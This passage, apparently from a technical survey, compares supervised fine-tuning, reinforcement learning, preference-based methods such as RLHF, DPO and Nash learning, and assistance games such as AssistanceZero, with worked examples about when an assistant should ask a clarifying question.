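The problems use an invented arithmetic in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around after 10. The symbols' meanings change with every problem. Each problem gives a list of operations and either the starting number or the result, and asks for the other. A model can work forward through the operations or backward from the end. Working forward is natural when the starting number is given, and working backward is natural when the result is given, but either strategy can in principle solve both kinds of problem.

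Three groups of models learned from 2,048 worked examples each, all with two to five operations. One group saw only forward reasoning, one saw only backward reasoning, and one saw a random mixture of the two. Every model then trained with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, with rewards only for correct final answers.

| Strategies in the SFT examples | Accuracy after SFT, 2–5 operations | Accuracy after RL, 6–9 operations |
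|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

The three groups had similar accuracy after SFT, but for different reasons. Models that could use only one strategy solved nearly all the problems that suited it and about 60% of the others. Models that could use both solved 80% because they used the wrong one half the time. In all three repetitions, RL trained these models to match the strategy to the problem. The other groups made essentially no progress on the problems that didn't suit their strategy.

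RL also made the strategies more reliable. In the group with both, the share of attempts that used the right strategy but got the wrong answer fell during training. Backward reasoning improved considerably on long problems of the kind it suits, but only when the RL problems were harder than the SFT examples. RL on problems of similar difficulty did not improve results on harder ones.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear during RL. They also found that when RL selects among existing strategies, the model can seem to be developing a new habit. When they set up RL so that 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, the model used forward reasoning about 90% of the time. Verma similarly says that RL sharpens a model's abilities without expanding them.

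That conclusion may be too broad. The experiment used one small model, two strategies and at most 1,000 training steps, so it doesn't show what longer training of larger models could do. The boundary also depends on what counts as a new strategy. A model that learns to chain known steps into longer solutions can solve problems it couldn't solve before, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify this as improvement of an old strategy. In the image version of the card game, Chu and colleagues found that RL improved the model's recognition of the cards as well as its equations.

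An assistant that sometimes asks about duplicates and sometimes guesses is like the model with both strategies, so RL with a suitable reward could teach it which requests it should ask about.

### Why SFT usually comes first

Chu and colleagues also tried RL on their base model without any SFT, but every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies, and the scoring program couldn't find an equation in them. Lin and colleagues had similar trouble because their base models rarely earned a positive reward. They gave the models just ten steps of SFT on worked reasoning before switching to RL.

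Even a little SFT before GRPO can make a large difference, because GRPO learns only from groups in which some attempts earn different rewards from others. If SFT raises a model's success rate from almost zero to 20%, about 83% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures.

Verma, whose book draws on RL runs with one or a few graphics processors, recommends that developers get SFT working first. If the reward then stays at zero, they should check the program that extracts the answer and add partial credit. Chu and colleagues' card game gave partial credit of this kind: 5 points for a correct equation, −1 for a valid equation with the wrong result, −2 for using numbers not on the cards and −3 for other invalid equations. A model that never reaches 24 can still learn to use the right numbers from these scores.

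Too much SFT can also limit what later RL achieves. Chu and colleagues started RL from a heavily overtrained SFT model that got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new navigation rule, and RL could not restore its ability to follow that rule. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the variety of the demonstrations determined what RL could later select, which is another reason to choose demonstrations carefully. SFT isn't always necessary, though. Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers successfully trained a different base model with RL alone.

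### Data and computing costs

For the same number of training tokens, RL needs more computation because the model must also write its attempts. Chu and colleagues estimate the cost of training a model with N parameters on D tokens as

SFT: 6ND

RL: 6ND + 2N · λD

where λ is the number of tokens processed while generating attempts for each token used in training. They estimate λ at 6 for the card game and 5.1 for navigation, so RL cost 3 times as much per training token in the first task and 2.7 times as much in the second. They gave both methods equal total computation, so the higher cost doesn't explain RL's better results.

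The formula leaves out the compute needed to produce demonstrations. A conventional program can find the answers in the card game with little compute, but producing worked reasoning takes more. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers from a model to get one correct answer per problem. Their strongest SFT dataset also relied mainly on a model already trained with RL, so a developer starting from nothing would need to use both methods. Reusing those answers to train further models could still save compute.

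On-policy distillation may need less computation than RL if a good teacher model exists. Verma cites a report by Alibaba's Qwen team that distillation reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation RL needed.

All these estimates come from tasks without a user in the conversation. In multi-turn RL, developers also have to generate the user's side of every attempt, while SFT can reuse recorded conversations. This makes SFT even cheaper relative to RL, unless the demonstrators knew the users' goals and developers have to pay for new recordings.

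## Preference-based training against both baselines

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one. Someone who would have immediately written the script for exact duplicates may still prefer a well-placed question when shown both replies. Preference-based training uses such choices, so it can in principle produce an assistant better than its demonstrators.

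### From choices to scores

Most methods assume that every reply has a hidden score *r*, and that people choose between two replies according to the difference in their scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that A is preferred |
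|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Nobody observes the scores, so a program has to infer them from raters' choices. Suppose a reward model gives the question about duplicates a score of 0.4 and the finished script 1.2, but a rater prefers the question. The scores imply a 31% probability of that choice, so the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. One gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the question's score by 0.69 and lowers the script's by the same amount. The probability of the rater's choice rises to 64%, and the loss falls to 0.44.

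Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also omits who the rater is and what the user wanted. If raters disagree because they imagine different users, the model can only treat the disagreement as noise.

### Two routes to a policy

The first route is RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that made the method well known. Contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model learned from these pairs, and PPO then maximized the average of

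r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where *y* is the policy's reply, π_ref is the model after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), leaves out the reward model and the PPO stage. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximizes the expression above is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

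where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the model after SFT responds to the duplicates request with a script 80% of the time and a question 20% of the time, the question scores 1 point more, and β is 0.5. The best policy then asks with probability 0.65. With β = 1 it would ask with probability 0.40, because the penalty holds it closer to the starting model.

Solving the equation for the score gives

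r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Z is a sum over all possible replies, far too many to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z cancels out. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

L = −log σ(β · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

Here *w* is the reply the rater preferred, *l* is the other reply, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). At the start of training π equals π_ref, so the policy gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. If raters prefer the question 73% of the time, the average loss is smallest when the policy asks 65% of the time. RLHF with a perfect reward model would reach the same policy, since a 73% preference corresponds to a score difference of 1.

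DPO and RLHF can still produce different policies, because real training has limited data. For a given pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two replies. A policy that asks with probability 0.065, writes the script with probability 0.035 and produces something else the other 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as the policy above. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) construct an example of this kind in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and prove that DPO can reach policies that RLHF could not. A reward model can also overrate replies that nobody compared, but in RLHF the policy generates its own replies during training, so the penalty applies whenever it starts producing strange ones.

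The PPO stage of RLHF is model-free reinforcement learning with a learned reward, so comparing RLHF with model-free reinforcement learning makes little sense. Comparing RLHF with SFT tests the effect of a different training signal. To test the effect of the reward, a study can keep PPO and change the source of the reward, as Wen and colleagues did with two reward models for question answering. DPO and PPO have the same objective in theory, so comparing them mostly tests the algorithm and the data it learns from.

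### SFT compared with RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues made the best-known comparison between SFT and RLHF. They started from GPT-3, in sizes from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank model outputs. They trained the SFT models on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They then used PPO to train the InstructGPT models on 31,000 more prompts, which had no human labels.

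Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons, which is a score difference of about 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which had neither kind of training, 85% of the time, and they preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, gave similar rankings.

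The SFT baseline was reasonable. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes through the data and chose the final version by its reward model score, so it had already benefited a little from preferences. Its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but further training still made people like its replies better, so this loss can be a poor guide to an SFT model's helpfulness.

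RLHF had more data, though, because it started from the SFT model and added the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how well the model would have done if the contractors had spent the same time writing more demonstrations. Their result shows that preferences improved a model that had already gone through SFT, but it remains unclear how much of the gain came from the additional human judgments and how much from collecting them as rankings.

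Rafailov and colleagues ran a test with closer to equal data. They used human preferences between pairs of summaries to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Further SFT on only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the initial SFT model. DPO, which used both summaries in each pair, did clearly better. The rejected summaries seem to have been useful, and a model that only imitates the preferred ones can't learn from them. PPO's advantage over SFT was less certain. In 122 human judgments, people chose PPO's summary 57% of the time and the SFT model's 43%.

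PPO also made InstructGPT worse on some public benchmarks for reading and common sense. Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by also training on ordinary pretraining text during the PPO stage, which didn't make contractors prefer the model any less.

The setup was poorly suited to teaching an assistant to ask questions, because training was single-turn. The contractors judging the replies had not written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where this was very unclear. Skipping those prompts removed many of the cases where a question would have helped most.

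### DPO compared with PPO

At first DPO seemed simpler and better than PPO. In the summarization experiment, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

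Xu and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used PPO badly. They started with a standard version, then rescaled the advantages in each batch to a common range, used much larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy instead of keeping it fixed at the SFT model. The table shows the results on a chat dataset, scored by a reward model not used in training, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

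| Training | Chat score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, standard | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO, rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| The same, moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

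Standard PPO did far worse than both SFT and DPO at programming, but after tuning it was the best of the three. Tuning did not change the order on chat, where standard PPO already scored higher than iterative DPO and well above ordinary DPO, which scored 0.611. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the tuned PPO model to ordinary DPO in 42% of comparisons, preferred DPO in 30%, and called the rest ties.

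The programming experiments didn't use human preferences. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests sorted them into winners and losers. If all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner, which the model might never have written. The result is good evidence that PPO made better use of test results with these 34-billion-parameter models, but weaker evidence about learning from people's choices. With 7-billion-parameter models, SFT did best on the introductory problems, at 30.0%, compared with 29.4% for PPO and 20.9% for iterative DPO.

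DPO's worst result came on CodeContests, a harder programming dataset. After DPO training on ready-made pairs of correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none of the problems and wrote meaningless code, while PPO solved 22.4%. This fits the weakness in the DPO loss described above.

DPO's results also depended on where the replies came from. In a safety experiment with Llama-2-7B, DPO on an existing set of preference pairs produced safe replies 55.4% of the time. Running SFT first on the dataset's safe replies raised this to 71.8%. Iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new replies and a reward model chooses between them, reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, though its replies were still less helpful than PPO's. Much of the safety gap between the two algorithms therefore came from the fixed data rather than the DPO loss. Zhao and colleagues group ordinary DPO with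 SFT for this reason.

### Recent controlled comparisons

Researchers can now use algorithms other than PPO and DPO. According to Jiang and colleagues, recent work favors methods without a value function, such as GRPO. DPO also has dozens of variants, most of which change its loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared a range of methods in about 240 training runs, all using the same software and the Qwen2.5 family of models. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. SimPO, one of the methods in the table, is a DPO variant that needs no reference model and divides each reply's log probability by its length.

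| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model (% correct) | 7-billion-parameter model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| A form of GRPO | 58.0 | not tested |

The order of SFT, DPO and SimPO reversed completely between the two sizes. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but answer format explains a large part of it. The scores in the table count an answer only if it has exactly the expected form. With a more lenient scoring program, the 7-billion-parameter SimPO model lost 4.9 points and the SFT model gained 3.9, leaving them at about 81% and 80%. The larger model could already solve most of the problems, and much of what the methods changed was how it presented the answers.

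Format also matters for interpreting the 3-billion-parameter results. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under strict scoring but 62.9% under lenient scoring. SFT beat DPO, 18.4% to 14.4%, but both scores are far below the untrained model's lenient score.

Li also tested 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original DPO after correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the five methods tested were within 0.54 points of one another. These results are a reason for caution about small differences between preference losses in other papers, especially when they come from a single run.

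The study is also limited because SFT learned from correct solutions in the dataset, while the preference methods learned from pairs that the model had generated, so the training data differed along with the loss. Every method used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them all. Two variants of GRPO nearly failed at the smallest size, one of them scoring 0.15%, but Xu and colleagues' results show that a few changes can greatly help a method that seems to fail.

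*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also finds small differences in average scores over a wider range of eight kinds of task, including writing, coding and role-play.

| Model | Before | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 6.23 |

PPO was the best of the three on one model and the worst on the other, and several models scored lower after training than before. ORPO, which combines SFT and a preference loss in a single stage, failed badly, lowering the Llama model's score to 2.12, but in Li's experiments it had the highest average of the 20 DPO versions.

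For chat with a larger model, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several preference losses, all of which improved the model on two benchmarks built from real user requests. On AlpacaEval 2, the paper's new method won 25.15% of comparisons and DPO won 24.60%. On Arena-Hard, the gap was 3.7 points. These results are stronger evidence for using preference data than for any particular algorithm.

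### Preferences that form a cycle

Every method so far except the test-based rewards assumes that one score per reply can describe people's choices. That assumption can fail even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose the assistant has three possible replies to the duplicates request, and users fall into three groups:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
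| 36% | Script for exact duplicates | Script for near-duplicates | Question |
| 32% | Script for near-duplicates | Question | Script for exact duplicates |
| 32% | Question | Script for exact duplicates | Script for near-duplicates |

The script for exact duplicates beats the script for near-duplicates with 68% of the votes, and the script for near-duplicates beats the question, also with 68%. But the question beats the script for exact duplicates with 64%. No scoring rule that gives each reply a single number can match all three results, because the first reply would have to score higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first.

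A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the highest score to the script for exact duplicates, because it wins slightly more often on average. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF would train the assistant to send that script every time, although 64% of users would rather have the question.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the scores with a preference model, which reads two replies together and predicts which one people will prefer. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

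π* = the policy π that maximizes the smallest value of P(π preferred to π′) over all policies π′

In this game, two policies each write a reply and the preferred one wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its policy alone. In the example above, the equilibrium policy sends the script for exact duplicates with probability 0.36, the script for near-duplicates with probability 0.28 and the question with probability 0.36. Every reply wins half the time against that mixture, so no policy can beat it on average.

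Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an equilibrium better reflects the variety of people's preferences. The equilibrium also changes gradually as the groups grow or shrink, while the RLHF solution can jump from one reply to another after a tiny change. But the equilibrium policy has no information about which group a user belongs to. It gives users their first choice only 33.4% of the time, compared with 36% for always sending the script for exact duplicates. If people disagree because they have different goals, the assistant still needs to find out what each user wants, even if it mixes the replies.

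#### Training against an opponent

The main algorithm, Nash-MD, works much like RLHF. The policy generates one reply and an opponent generates another. The preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the policy's reply. The reward is this probability minus one half, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. A policy-gradient step then makes winning replies more likely. This too is model-free reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on the opponent.

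The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the SFT model, formed by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. A policy that always plays against itself may go around the cycle without settling, while one that always plays against the SFT model learns only to exploit that model's weaknesses. Munos and colleagues prove that training against the blend leads to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, but their proof covers only policies whose reply probabilities can all be stored in a table, not neural networks.

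The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The RLHF baseline started from the same SFT model, trained for the same 10,000 steps, and used a reward model the same size as the preference model. The baseline's penalty was the best of five settings tried. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison.

| SFT model's share in the opponent | Wins against the SFT model (%) | Wins against RLHF (%) |
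|---|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays against itself) | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 |
| 1 (the policy plays against the SFT model) | 94.3 | 14.8 |

RLHF beat the SFT model 99.0% of the time, the highest rate of any method, but the best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of its comparisons with RLHF. Win rates against SFT were so high that they hid most of the differences between the other methods, so a weak common baseline can make very different policies look equally good. The policy in the last row learned to beat one opponent but lost badly to another.

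Munos and colleagues don't claim that their method is superior. The preference model agreed with human ratings slightly more often than the reward model did (about 78% against 76%), and the penalties differed in strength, so the two methods differed in more than the game. The 59.8% is also the best result among several mixtures, and the judge was a language model.

Later papers have mostly tried to make the training more stable. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) proves faster convergence and reports higher win rates than earlier Nash methods after the same number of passes through the data. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that simple self-play amounts to repeatedly applying IPO, a DPO variant, to newly generated replies, and adds a step to stabilize it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats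 cycles in real preferences as quite possible, though Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long disagreed about whether individual people have them.

### Self-play from demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen, Yihe Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sets a model against an opponent but needs no human preferences. It starts with an SFT model and uses the same kind of demonstrations. The current model writes a reply to each prompt, and training then uses a loss very similar to DPO's, always treating the expert's reply as the winner and the model's as the loser. The updated model writes the losing replies for the next round.

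SPIN stops changing the model once the model's replies have the same distribution as the expert's, because nothing then distinguishes winning replies from losing ones. SPIN therefore has the same goal as imitation learning, although it uses an algorithm from preference-based training. If the demonstrators knew each user's goal, a perfect SPIN model would never ask about it, just like a perfect imitator. Nash learning could in principle favor the question if people preferred it to both scripts, even if it was rare in the demonstrations.

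### Preferences over whole conversations

When raters compare single replies, they have to imagine what a question would lead to. Showing them two complete conversations removes the guesswork. In 2024, Lior Shani and colleagues extended Nash learning to this setting with MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization). In a test where a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student, MTPO outperformed RLHF baselines, including ones trained on single-turn preferences. In a second environment with an explicit reward, MTPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on the reward itself, although it was trained only on which of two conversations was better. Munos and colleagues point out that its convergence guarantee weakens when the starting model gives some replies very low probability, which is normal for language models.

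REFUEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues also published in 2024, gives credit to individual turns. From the same point in a conversation, the policy writes two replies and continues both conversations to the end. Training then adjusts the replies' probabilities so that the difference between them predicts the difference in later reward. With Llama-3.1-70B playing the user, REFUEL worked better than the single-turn methods DPO and REBEL. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL also beat Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. Both papers relied on simulated users, so their results carry the risks that Suh and colleagues found when they changed the simulator.

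Using whole conversations doesn't settle which algorithm is best. In CollabLLM's experiments, the order of PPO and online DPO depended on the task.

Even a perfectly accurate comparison of two conversations doesn't record how much better one was. Suppose users compare an assistant that guesses they mean exact duplicates with one that asks first. For the 60% of users who meant exact duplicates, guessing has a return of 1 and asking has a return of 0.9. For the other 40%, guessing has a return of 0 and asking still has a return of 0.9. If each user reliably picks the better conversation, guessing wins 60% of the comparisons, although asking has the higher average return.

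The result changes if users are less consistent when the difference is small. The table assumes users follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to the return times a constant. A larger constant means more consistent choices.

| Users' choices | Exact-duplicate users who prefer asking | Near-duplicate users who prefer asking | All users who prefer asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better conversation | 0% | 100% | 40% |
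| Scores are 20 times the return | 12% | 100% | 47% |
| Scores are 5 times the return | 38% | 99% | 62% |

Less consistent users would provide better training data here, because their near-random choices between returns of 1 and 0.9 show that the difference is small. With perfectly consistent users, RLHF and Nash learning would both train the assistant to guess. Reinforcement learning on the returns would train it to ask, but someone would first have to measure how much each conversation was worth to the user.

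## Assistance games against both baselines

Training on returns requires someone to measure what each conversation was worth to the user. Developers who train an assistant in an assistance game don't need this measurement because they choose the goal themselves. They give the goal to a user model and hide it from the assistant, and a program calculates the reward the two share.

### The game with and without a fixed user

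*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an early version of the assistance game. The user has one of a finite set of goals, such as reaching a particular folder on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. The user follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one, so the assistant can treat the user as part of the environment.

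Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the user a second player. Their game has these parts:

- states of the world, *s*
- actions for the user, *a*_H, and for the assistant, *a*_R
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals θ, and a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, and a discount for later rewards

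At each step, both players see the state, choose actions and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected return.

In an assistance game, the user is also a player and can choose actions that teach the assistant. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the goal θ is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The user first makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A user working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But if all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, an assistant that sees two paperclips will make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the user makes one of each, the assistant can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the user loses 0.04 on the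 first two items but gains 3.2 on the assistant's.

Solving the game for both players at once takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single decision-maker could in principle solve it by choosing, at every step, a rule that gives the user's action for each possible goal. With 5 user actions and 10 goals, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that exact methods therefore work only for very small games.

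Fixing the user model, as Shah and others proposed in 2020, leaves the assistant as the only one with a decision to make. The combined state is (s, θ). The user model draws an action that depends on both, the world moves to its next state, and θ stays the same. The assistant observes the user's action and the new state, and it can update its belief *b* about the goal with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

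Here π_H is the user model's policy. In the duplicates example, the assistant starts with a belief of 0.6 that the user means exact duplicates and 0.4 that they mean near-duplicates. Suppose the user opens two records that differ only in the spelling of the street, as would 10% of users who mean exact duplicates and 50% of those who mean near-duplicates. The belief in near-duplicates rises to 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.77. Asking a question earns 0.9, so it is still better than guessing. If the user opens a second such pair, the belief reaches 0.94, and guessing becomes better than asking because it now earns 0.94.

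The formula contains no factor for the assistant's own action, so an assistant that solves the game correctly doesn't make the mistake that causes self-delusion in imitators, treating its own guesses as evidence. However, a fixed user model can't learn to teach this particular assistant.

Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with a fixed user, so no fast general algorithm is known for it. Their proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end, but real users are usually more informative. They also studied an easier class of games, in which help never does harm and each helpful action earns a bonus of 1. In these games, they showed that a simple assistant that looks one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its average loss is at most the entropy of the goals in bits, which is 10 for 1,024 equally likely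 goals.

### Building a house that only the user can see

Earlier studies of assistance games had about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft-like game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a house that someone built in a Minecraft study, scaled down if necessary. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The players don't talk, so the assistant learns about the house only by watching the other player.

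The reward for each step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where d is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current grid into the house, and s′ is the grid after the step. A correct block action earns +1 and a wrong one −1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its text and results use the rule given here.) If an action is correct with probability *p*, it earns 2p − 1 on average, so acting beats doing nothing only when *p* is above one half. Mistakes are cheap to repair, since breaking a wrong block earns back the point it cost.

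Some help requires little knowledge of the house. An assistant can dig out the foundation once the user has marked its outline, but the final decorations depend on details it can't guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with a user model that imitates recorded players, then tested each assistant with the same user model in 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | User's block actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
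|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| The same, with a block-placing loss | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

The best PPO assistant saved the user 9 actions, and AssistanceZero saved 42. The block-placing loss is an extra training signal that makes the assistant more likely to choose the right block type wherever it places a block that the house needs.

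### How AssistanceZero predicts and plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero plans by simulating possible continuations, which it can do because it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. An assistant in the Minecraft game isn't given the user's next action or the correct blocks, so it has to predict both.

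One neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each assistant action (the policy)
- the expected future reward (the value)
- for each cell of the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- the probability of each user action

The assistant chooses its action with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time.

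1. Starting from the current situation, the search picks an assistant action. It favors actions that have scored well so far, that the policy considers likely, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a user action from the predicted probabilities and works out the new grid.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house. If a cell has a 70% chance of being wood, placing wood there is worth about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
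4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that is new to the tree, and asks the network for its value there.
5. It passes the result back up the tree, updating the average score of every action along the way.

In the first step, the search chooses the action with the highest

Q + c · π · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the action's average score so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, π is the policy's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries from that situation. The constant c is 1. Suppose that after 16 tries, placing wood has Q = 0.6, π = 0.3 and n = 12, and digging has Q = 0.5, π = 0.5 and n = 4. Placing wood gets 0.69 and digging gets 0.90, so the next simulation tries digging, although placing wood has the better average.

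After many games, training adjusts each output separately. The policy learns to match how often the search chose each action, and the value learns to match the rewards that followed. The house prediction learns from the real house, which the developers know, and the user prediction learns from the user model's actions. A penalty keeps the house predictions from changing too quickly. Without it, the network overfits to the houses it has seen most recently. In a smaller test, removing the penalty lowered the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%, though the uncertainty on each figure was about five percentage points.

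The assistant did just as well when it skipped the search at test time and used only the policy output, so test-time planning doesn't explain its lead over PPO. The search helped during training by giving the policy better actions to learn from.

### Why PPO built so little

Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO failed because its reward was too noisy. The shared reward depends on the user's actions as well as the assistant's, and an action that is sensible given the information the assistant has can still turn out wrong. PPO has to learn from this signal both to predict the house and to act on its prediction. Early in training, most of its block actions are wrong, so it most easily learns to leave blocks alone.

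They tried 21 combinations of settings, which allow a partial test of this explanation. Only two produced an assistant that built more than 1% of the house. The table compares four combinations, all without memory.

| Reward | Block-placing loss | House-prediction loss | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | no | 0.3 |
| Own actions only | no | no | 0.0 |
| Own actions only | yes | no | 7.2 |
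| Own actions only | yes | yes | 2.8 |

Removing the user's actions from the reward raised the result from 0.3% to 7.2% when the block-placing loss was used, which supports the idea that noise was part of the problem. It did not help here without that loss. The main comparison reports 3.5% for what appears to be the same combination, so PPO's results may vary by several points between training runs.

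The house-prediction loss trained PPO's network to predict the real house, as AssistanceZero's network is trained to do. This should have helped if PPO had lacked only a good prediction, but the result fell to 2.8%. One possible reason is that PPO has no equivalent of AssistanceZero's search, which turns predictions directly into actions, so it still had to learn from rewards how to use what the network had learned about the house. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation, as long as the emphasis is on connecting prediction to action and not on prediction alone.

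The results on memory are harder to explain, since a good assistant should remember what the user has done. Without memory, AssistanceZero's share of the house fell to −0.6%, meaning its wrong actions slightly outweighed its right ones. Yet all ten PPO versions with memory built less than 1%, and the best PPO assistant had no memory, though it could still get some information about the past by seeing who had last changed each block. PPO apparently failed to train the memory, the part of the network that AssistanceZero relied on most.

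PPO learned the controls well enough to complete 99% of a house within ten minutes when Laidlaw and colleagues trained it to build alone with the target house visible. But by the settings they list, that training lasted 100 rounds of 640 parallel games with 500 steps each, or 32 million steps. The PPO assistant trained for 300 rounds of 256 games with 64 steps each, or 4.9 million steps. PPO therefore had more than six times as much practice on the easier problem, and the results don't show what the assistant would have learned with equal practice.

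### Choosing a user model

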